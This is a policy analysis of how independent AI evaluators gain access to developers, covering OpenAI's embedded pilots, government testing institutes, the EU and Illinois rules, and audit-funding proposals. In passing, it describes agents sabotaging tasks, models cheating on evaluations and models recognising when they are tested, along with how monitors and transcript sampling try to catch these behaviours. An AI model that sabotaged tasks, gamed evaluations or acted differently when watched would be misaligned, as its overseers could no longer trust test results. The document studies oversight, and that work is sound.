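METR's main task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints from that run and read its monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. They have also preliminarily agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

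Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the trainers wanted). It can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. It can read their raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and documents from safety cases. A more complete assessment, with broader access, should follow in early 2027, although the two organisations have not settled the details. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

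### How far OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise

Transluce states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme. She told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor who can't check Slack, as an employee would, has to know whom to ask to find out what staff knew about a problem and when.

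Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. A company with valuable secrets has some reason for such a rule, but it also prevents an employee who thinks management is hiding a problem from raising it with Apollo privately.

| | What OpenAI said it would offer | What the terms or the evaluators describe |
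|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | "Employee-like access" (September) | Selected models and records for each assessment, and no Slack |
| Stages covered | Training, evaluation, internal use and public release (September) | Different parts for different assessors; Apollo and OpenAI dispute how much of training Apollo may examine |
| Conversations | Discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible (November) | Apollo may talk to approved employees, and may ask to talk to others |
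| Further access | Deeper relationships over time (November) | Transluce may ask for more, and OpenAI decides |

OpenAI told NPR there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

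The lack of standards is a good reason to start with small pilots, but it doesn't explain the gap between the pilots and the pledge, because there were no standards in September either. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy what OpenAI promised under the White House accord, but notes that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's stronger commitment. He is glad the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to hold them. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has a personal dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce, which has no publicly known dispute with the company, describes the same gap.

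Altman's phrase was also vague, because employees at large companies don't all have the same access. A salesperson at OpenAI presumably can't inspect a training run. The pledge would have been easier to enforce if it had named a kind of employee, such as a safety researcher, or listed the systems evaluators could use.

### The December dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media about Apollo's access. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted Apollo's whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Chen called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", and said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued. Faisal (2026) quotes both in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

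Several articles covered the dispute but add little independent evidence. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) bases its account of the narrowed scope on the same remark by Meinke. Both articles also cite Nightingale, which considers the access too limited to assess the claims assigned to Apollo. Nightingale is Von Arx's organisation, so its memo and her earlier comments to NPR count as one critic's view. Only Meinke and Chen have described the negotiations from the inside, and each works for one of the parties.

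Both statements may be accurate, because OpenAI had planned the work in two stages, and Meinke was describing the full assessment while Chen was describing the initial access. But the first stage was supposed to include "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviours. Access to one part of one model's training would be much less than that. In the reported reply, Chen didn't specify what OpenAI did intend to provide.

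The difference matters because Apollo is supposed to test for subversion. Records from one part of a model's training might show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether a later part did or what the model has done since OpenAI's engineers began using it. With only those records, Apollo could conclude little about subversion during internal use, however carefully its six staff worked.

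Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly how OpenAI limits its work. Without that right, the public might have learned of the narrow scope only from the final reports, or not at all. EconoTimes reports that Apollo had already said the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo titled the project *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*.

### Why access is not evidence

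Even if OpenAI gave Apollo everything it asked for, readers would still need to know what Apollo had done with it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title, and examines how to ensure that evaluators' results are useful now that key AI companies have promised access to their operations.

Suppose a company's agents have completed ten million tasks for its staff, and the company gives an embedded evaluator access to all the transcripts. The evaluator reads 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds no sabotage. It can then say with 95% confidence that sabotage occurs in fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks, which still allows for nearly 10,000 cases among the ten million. If the company chose the 3,000 transcripts, the evaluator can't draw this conclusion, because the company may have left out the worst ones. The evaluator could truthfully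 report having access to ten million transcripts in both cases, so readers would learn almost nothing from that statement alone.

The evaluator could search more efficiently by reading only the transcripts that software flags as suspicious. Its conclusion would then depend on how much sabotage the software misses. The evaluator could estimate this by planting known examples of sabotage among the records, but a six-week pilot may not allow enough time to plan and do that.

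OpenAI's use of specific claims helps because an evaluator checking a claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" knows which records it needs and what would count against the claim. An evaluator with only a general invitation to look around may collect interesting observations that don't settle any question. But the company chooses the claims, and it may leave out the question that worries the evaluator most or word a claim so that it is easy to support. METR's freedom to set its own priorities within the chosen training run is therefore valuable, although METR can't search a run that OpenAI did not select.

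### Does embedding reduce dependence?

Evaluators who work inside the company depend less on what the developer tells them, because they can compare an official account with the logs and ask an engineer about a discrepancy. They can also publish findings that an evaluator with only API access could not, such as METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concerns in the field and that some people responded by calling for new regulation.

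But the evaluator also has more to lose. If a developer refuses to let an evaluator test a model through its API, the evaluator can usually test it after release. It can't inspect internal use later, because those logs and conversations never become public. Apollo's pilot commits six people for four months, or two years of one person's work, and much of that effort would be wasted if OpenAI ended the arrangement halfway through. METR is in a similar position at Anthropic, where its six people are about a sixth of its staff if it still has the roughly 35 employees that Gyges counted.

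Money matters less here than in most worries about evaluators. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it would survive the loss of any developer's free credit. But both evaluators need a company's permission to work inside it, however much money they have.

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but the power to approve staff could also let a company reject a researcher who had embarrassed it and cite confidentiality as the reason. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this.

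According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire evidently wants to stay separate, but its owners know that OpenAI might return and that a good relationship could earn them a great deal of money.

The developer also depends on the evaluators to some extent. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued against government-led oversight partly by saying that the industry can host outside organisations such as Apollo. That argument would be weaker if Apollo left and explained why. This gives Apollo some bargaining power, but an evaluator can't threaten to leave over every small dispute, such as a request for more logs, and if it did leave, it would lose its access to the company.

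### Inspectors with legal authority

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. Nuclear inspectors are an even closer comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants, where they work every day. Its regulations require the plant to give them the same access as regular employees, which is roughly what Altman promised to evaluators.

| | Resident inspector at a US nuclear plant | Transluce at OpenAI |
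|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the inspection | The regulator | OpenAI and Transluce, by agreement |
| Who chooses the staff | The regulator | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval |
| Access | The same as a regular plant employee's | What the agreement lists, and more if OpenAI agrees |
| Who provides the office | The plant, because the rules require it | OpenAI, under the agreement |
| How long it lasts | As long as the regulator wants | Six weeks, with a larger assessment planned |
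| After a serious finding | The regulator can fine the operator or shut the plant | Transluce can tell the public, if the finding concerns a released model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

A nuclear plant gives its inspectors an office, and operators' fees cover most of the regulator's budget. The same kinds of support raise suspicion when an AI company provides them. They do less harm at a nuclear plant because the operator has to provide them, and can't withhold its fee after a harsh report or ask for a more agreeable inspector. When OpenAI gives an evaluator a desk and a laptop, the risk comes mostly from OpenAI's ability to take them away.

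Bank examiners have similar powers. They can demand a bank's records and question its officers, and their agencies can fine the bank or restrict its business. An embedded AI evaluator may be more skilled than any government inspector and may find more, but it still has to persuade the company or the public to act on its findings.

### The risk of growing too close

Even inspectors with legal authority have been subject to *capture*, in which overseers come to share the interests or worldview of the industry they oversee. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He described a culture in which supervisors deferred to the banks, despite having legal authority over them, and staff were reluctant to speak up.

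An embedded evaluator can be captured by the company without bribes or dishonesty. It needs engineers to explain unfamiliar systems, and the friendly ones explain more. After a few months, the evaluator may know why a safeguard is late, how hard the team has worked on it and how much worse it was last year. All of this may be true and relevant, but it makes it harder to write that the safeguard is inadequate. The evaluator may also stop noticing practices that would have shocked it in the first week.

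AI evaluators start out closer to the companies they evaluate than bank supervisors do to banks, since some already have social or professional ties there. OpenAI's embedded programme includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These can address a job offer or a known friendship, but not the ordinary sympathy that develops between people who work together.

Short visits limit this sympathy, but six days also gives an investigator little time to understand how a company trains its models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission guards against sympathy by limiting how long an inspector may stay at one plant. Rotating staff is harder for a small non-profit, because few people have the skills and each replacement has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. An easier precaution is to have colleagues who never work at the company review the evidence and the draft report,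 but the agreement must let the embedded staff show them the confidential evidence.

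## Government institutes and legal duties

A government institute can write a harsh report without losing income, but it may still lose access to the developer's next model. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, notes that leading developers voluntarily let the British AI Security Institute test their models before release. No British law requires them to. The institute therefore depends on developers' consent for access, much as METR does, although developers have other reasons to please a government that may regulate them or buy their products.

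### The American agreements

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, made the first American agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release, and to do research with it. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart published two reports, one on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. The Claude report appeared four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

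In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. Meta and Amazon, which have taken part in METR's pilot risk assessments, were not among the five.

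NIST, CAISI's parent body, outlined the terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and experts from other parts of government may take part. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they don't always do so. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased.

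NIST did not say how long CAISI gets with a model, whether it sees the chain of thought, or who decides what it may publish. The agreements do not appear to be public. CAISI had only a week each with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so a standing agreement doesn't seem to give it long to test models.

NIST describes the product improvements that follow from this testing as voluntary. In 2025 CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day of receiving the report. The company had a strong incentive to fix flaws that would have hurt its customers, but it would have much less incentive to follow advice to postpone a launch, and nothing NIST has described would require it to.

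CAISI has since stopped publishing its research. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that Congress began asking in August why the reports had suddenly stopped. Because the terms of the agreements are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a developer or the White House objected, or whether the centre had lost too many staff to write the reports.

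### Models the British institute missed

The British government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025) and OpenAI (July 2025). Both mention work with the AI Security Institute, but neither is legally binding or guarantees the institute access to a particular model or a particular testing window. The institute publishes findings about named models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and some of these findings appear in the developers' system cards. It is not publicly known whether the institute could publish findings over a developer's objection.

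The institute's access was patchy in 2024 but improved in 2025. Stan, citing Politico, reports that in September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. An official told Politico that the companies were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

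If a model can find flaws in government computers, the government that gets it first can start fixing them first. That is a serious reason for governments, including Britain's, to want the model early.

Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and said it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was the second Anthropic model in a month that the institute did not receive for testing, and that the request also covered OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute did get to test Astra, which OpenAI also released that month, but ran out of time to finish.

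The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute could do little to solve the problem, which it had not caused. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, by ABC News' figures, but a larger budget doesn't give it access to a model that a developer has agreed not to send.

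### What a government can add to a test

Government testers can use secret information about who might misuse a model and how. The AI Security Institute says that a test needs to follow a specific path from a model's ability to real harm, and that working out these paths in detail often requires highly sensitive information about the methods and people involved. It therefore concentrates on areas such as national security, where officials know things that outside researchers don't.

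If a model gives good advice on 18 of the 20 steps in making a weapon and fails on the other two, a private evaluator would report a score of 90% and might call the model dangerous. An official with access to intelligence might know that earlier attempts by terrorist groups all failed at those two steps, in which case the model adds less danger than the score implies. Or the official might know of a group that has already mastered those two steps and needs help with the rest, in which case a model with the same score adds much more danger.

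In the United States, CAISI draws on specialists from several agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it convenes. Its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, where experts can ask classified questions that they can't send through a company's ordinary API.

The drawback is that the public can't see the evidence. When a company redacts a METR report, METR can at least tell readers that something important is missing. An official who bases a conclusion on an intelligence file may be unable to say even that. Government involvement also doesn't make a test proof that a system is safe. In an early statement of its approach, the AI Security Institute said the science was too young for independent evaluations to give confident assurance of safety.

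### Dependence on the government of the day

CAISI's staff answer to politicians, and its leadership has changed repeatedly in the past year. Its director was dismissed in April within days of taking the job. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the new agreements in May and resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

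ABC News cites two unnamed former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says three senior officials were to report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross runs the office that asked developers to keep their models from the British.

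Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. More money would help, since the centre gets $10 million a year, while METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Nobody has shown that an official changed a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing, because the centre no longer publishes its reports.

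Both institutes also belong to governments that want their AI industries to grow. When the Commerce Department renamed the American institute CAISI in 2025, it told the institute to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, in addition to its testing work. That September, CAISI reported in an evaluation that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance and security. This finding suited the department, but it may be right, and other researchers can check it because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. They can't check a reassuring CAISI finding about an unreleased American model in the same way, so such a finding deserves more caution.

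The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day it announced a memorandum with Anthropic, which is largely about using AI in public services. A later memorandum with OpenAI covers possible investment in British data centres as well as cooperation with the institute. There is no public evidence that hopes of investment have softened the institute's findings, but a minister close to agreeing a data centre deal would not welcome a highly critical report on the company funding it.

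### Powers to test and duties to hire

A law can reduce an evaluator's dependence on developers in two ways. It can give a public body the power to test a model, so the state picks the testers and the company must give them access. Or it can require the company to hire an outside evaluator, which guarantees an evaluation but usually lets the company choose the evaluator.

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act provides a power to test. Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets rules for hiring outside evaluators. In Illinois, SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an annual audit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge with no legal force.

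| | AI Act, Article 92 | EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | European Commission | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays | European Commission | Left to the two sides | Developer, but pay can't depend on the result | Not specified |
| Access | API or other technical means, including source code | Appropriate access, with no fixed minimum | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Not specified |
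| Main limits and exceptions | Only to check compliance when other information falls short, or to investigate systemic risks | Models similar to one already judged safe; no qualified evaluator available | Smaller developers; those following an equivalent federal rule | Covers only the six signatories |
| Applies from | 2 August 2026 | August 2025 | 1 January 2028 | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
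| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None under the Code itself | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92, it can test a model if the documents it has requested are not enough to establish whether the company is complying. It can also test one of the most capable models to investigate a risk to the whole Union, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

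The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Its request for access must give reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. A developer therefore cannot simply refuse the Office, as it can CAISI or the British institute.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the testing, provided they are independent of AI companies. It needs them because finding out what a model can do takes technical skill as well as legal authority. In 2025 it put about €9 million of technical work on AI safety out to tender. The experts may come from the same small field that developers draw on, but they would work for the Commission, so a developer could not replace them after a bad result.

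Article 92 is less useful for catching problems before release. The Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the European market, and the two grounds for testing suit an investigation better than a routine check on every launch. By December 2026, the power had been in force for only four months. If the Office accepts only API access, it will have the same difficulty as other evaluators with models that recognise when they are being tested.

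### The EU Code's rules on outside evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but does not specify whether the testers must come from inside or outside the company. Appendix 3.5 of the Code is stricter and says a signatory must have outside evaluators, as well as its own staff, test a model for each systemic risk. The outside evaluators need expertise in that risk, experience of testing models and adequate security, and they must agree to protect confidential information.

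A signatory can skip this step if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the full process, with regard to the risk in question. A signatory can also skip the step if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

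The second exception may matter a good deal because there are so few specialist evaluators. A company could avoid scrutiny by setting its security requirements too high for any small non-profit to meet, and reporting that its search had failed. However, the Code requires signatories to explain to the AI Office why they used no outside evaluator, or why they chose the ones they did. The Office could compare a company's explanation with what the rejected evaluators say.

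The Code also protects evaluators' test material better than most private contracts are known to. Signatories promise not to store or analyse evaluators' inputs to a model, or its responses, without the evaluators' express permission. The Code's yardstick for testing time is 20 business days, and few recent testing windows have been that long.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but it can argue that it does so by other means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching the Act itself, which gives signatories a reason to follow the Code.

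### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York ask developers only to describe how they use third parties. New York's legislature originally passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of talks that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

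The audit applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. From 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's main safety section. That section requires companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on their risk assessments, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about those risks.

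The auditor doesn't have to test a model. If a company's framework commits it to testing every new model for skill at cyberattacks, the auditor can check whether the company ran those tests. A company can pass the audit easily if its framework commits it to very little. The company must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not specify how much outside testing is enough.

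The audit could still catch some things that a model test can't, because the auditor must see the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. METR had such access when it discovered that Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" stood for a central estimate just below two. An auditor who found a similar gap in a report covered by the Illinois law could ask whether the public wording was misleading. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

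The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, but can't make the payment depend on the findings. It can still choose another auditor the following year, so an auditor that wants repeat business has the same incentive to please the developer as any other paid evaluator. The law also bars an auditor if either side has a "financial interest" in the other, a term the bill's definitions don't cover. Shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether Accenture's business of installing Claude for its clients would. If it does, Anthropic might not be allowed to use Accenture for this audit.

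Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first. Ordinary auditing firms may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

The reporting rules are better than those in most private agreements. The auditor has to list the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe what they examined. The Audit Cards survey found that evaluation reports have been weakest on this kind of information. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it.

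But the developer also redacts the report. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. Under the bill the Illinois Senate passed, even the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted report. The officials who enforce the law may therefore know little more about a company's problems than the public does, unless they can obtain the full version some other way.

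Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the law. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that just meets the threshold and 0.005% for one with $20 billion in revenue. A developer might reasonably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

A company can also comply with Illinois law by following a federal rule that the state agency has designated as equivalent. That rule would have to require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires, so a purely voluntary federal scheme should not be enough.

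### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it sets out four layers of checks on each company, including evaluation by outsiders and supervision by an independent board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start".

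The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan lists SpaceX as a signatory, while earlier reports list xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026.

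The deadline may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have outside evaluators, but it could matter more for the other signatories. No single American arrangement covers all the leading companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five developers in CAISI's agreements.

The pledges remain voluntary, and as of November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies keep them, according to ABC News. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not release it. A White House official told Curi that the companies understood what the framework requires, but without the text the public cannot compare what they do with what they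 agreed to.

The government can pressure a company that ignores the accord. Anthropic appears to have complied with the request to keep its models from the British, and earlier in 2026 the US government blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg. But officials would have to want to use that pressure on behalf of evaluators, and the White House has so far preferred to let the industry regulate itself.

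A signatory could also meet the deadline for hiring an auditor without learning anything about its models. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that signs a contract on 31 December will have hired its auditor on time, even if the audit begins after its next model is on sale.

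## Arrangements proposed to make evaluators independent

The Illinois law and the EU Code require developers to use outside evaluators but let developers choose them. Several proposals would have someone else choose or pay the evaluators. Others would leave both to the developer and try to limit the harm with rules about who may evaluate a model, for how long, and what they must disclose publicly about themselves.

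### Pooled funds and levies

Tech Policy Press published a plan in 2025 under which each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, then roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would choose and pay the evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum would recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding.

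Under such a fund, a developer could no longer punish an evaluator by hiring a different one. The cost would be small for companies of this size, though even the smallest of those contributions would match CAISI's annual budget. Evaluators would still have a reason to please whoever controlled the fund. If the developers had too much influence over it, they would share an interest in choosing lenient evaluators.

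A voluntary fund also lasts only as long as its members want to pay. A levy required by law does not have that problem, but lawmakers would have to choose carefully what to base it on. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending, so under the 0.05% formula it could pay far less than a rival that builds data centres. A charge on revenue, or on the computing power used in training, would be harder to avoid.

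The plan cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. A pooled fund would have replaced Andersen's audit fee but not its consulting fees, and it similarly would not affect Accenture's income from Claude. A fund also cannot give evaluators access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses to provide it.

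There is also a separate economic argument for sharing the funding of tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) points out that a good test benefits many people who never pay for it. In its model, the organisation that builds a test captures only a share α of the test's value to society, and invests until another dollar of spending brings it a dollar of benefit. If α is 0.2, it stops when the next dollar would still produce $5 of public value, although more spending would be worthwhile for society until the next dollar produced only $1.

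The model doesn't show how large α is in practice, but it suggests that a fund should pay for writing new held-out tests as well as for running evaluations. Writing the tests is expensive, and a developer paying for one evaluation has little reason to cover that cost.

### Assigning evaluators to developers

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. This is slightly overstated, given the work of the government institutes, but it is true of nearly all private testing before release. The proposed clearinghouse would provide accreditation, funding and independence.

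A neutral body could assign evaluators much as some courts assign judges. It would keep a list of qualified evaluators for each type of risk, remove any with a conflict of interest or no free staff, and draw one of the rest at random. The developer could object only for a stated reason, such as a security problem, and the body would rule on the objection.

If developers were assigned an evaluator instead of choosing one, they could no longer pick one for its leniency. Evaluators would have much less reason to fear losing future work, and would gain nothing from a reputation for going easy on developers. The running costs would be modest, but developers would have to share confidential information with unfamiliar evaluators, and would lose the convenience of working with people who already know their systems. The assigned evaluator would still need the developer to provide the model, the documents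 and enough time.

### The experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

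The existing rules looked strict. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike it off for filing false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). At such prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

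The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half to the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. For the plants in the new arrangement, they picked auditors at random and paid each a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.

Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places during unannounced visits called *back-checks*, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

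| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Random assignment, central payment, back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Average pollution about six months after the last audits | Baseline | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

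False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer account of the experiment, gives the dust figures and defines "just under" as between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors placed nearly three quarters of plants in that range, where a result satisfied the law without looking suspiciously clean.

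Plants also polluted less once they had honest auditors, and the dirtiest plants improved the most. One measure of organic waste in water fell by half.

In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that firms working under both systems at the same time (15 of the 34 in 2010) reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking better people. How honestly a firm reported depended heavily on who hired it and whether anyone checked its work. This matters for AI because evaluators often answer doubts about their independence by pointing to the integrity of their staff.

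The new system cost about $580 more per plant each year, with $400 going to doing the audits properly and $180 to the back-checks. The researchers valued the cleaner air and water at about $7,275 per plant. However, they called both the cost and benefit estimates tentative and could not rule out that the reform had no net benefit to society.

### Why the parts of the experiment are hard to separate

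The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each one achieved. Accuracy pay came a year later. Comparing the two years gives some evidence that it helped further, but it wasn't tested in a separate random trial.

Duflo and colleagues also give reasons to think that the parts depend on each other. If auditors had received higher pay without back-checks, plants could have bribed them. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors would still have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment wouldn't have been enough if the fee hadn't covered the cost of the work.

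People who propose a pooled fund for AI therefore can't cite the 80% reduction as evidence for central payment alone. A fund that paid evaluators centrally but let developers choose them, or never checked their work, would be untested.

### How AI evaluation differs

Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them by lottery, since more wanted to take part in the new system than there were plants to audit. The AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve members, and they specialise in different risks. If only three organisations can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, and one has a conflict of interest while another is busy, a random draw will always pick the third, and both the developer and the evaluator can predict this.

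The pollution auditors also had a fixed standard to measure against, such as the limit of 150 parts per million for dust from a boiler chimney. Two competent teams using the same equipment should get similar readings. But METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold, depending on how METR treated cheating by the model. If a second evaluator had reported a figure in between, nobody could have determined which evaluator had earned the bonus for accuracy.

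Back-checks, in which a second team rescores a sample of transcripts, could still show whether an evaluator followed its own scoring rules. Suppose an evaluator publishes scores for 200 transcripts and misapplied its rules to 20 of them. A second team that rescored 40 of the 200 at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. Rescoring would not show whether the rules were good, but it would cost little, and the second team could work from saved transcripts without access to the model.

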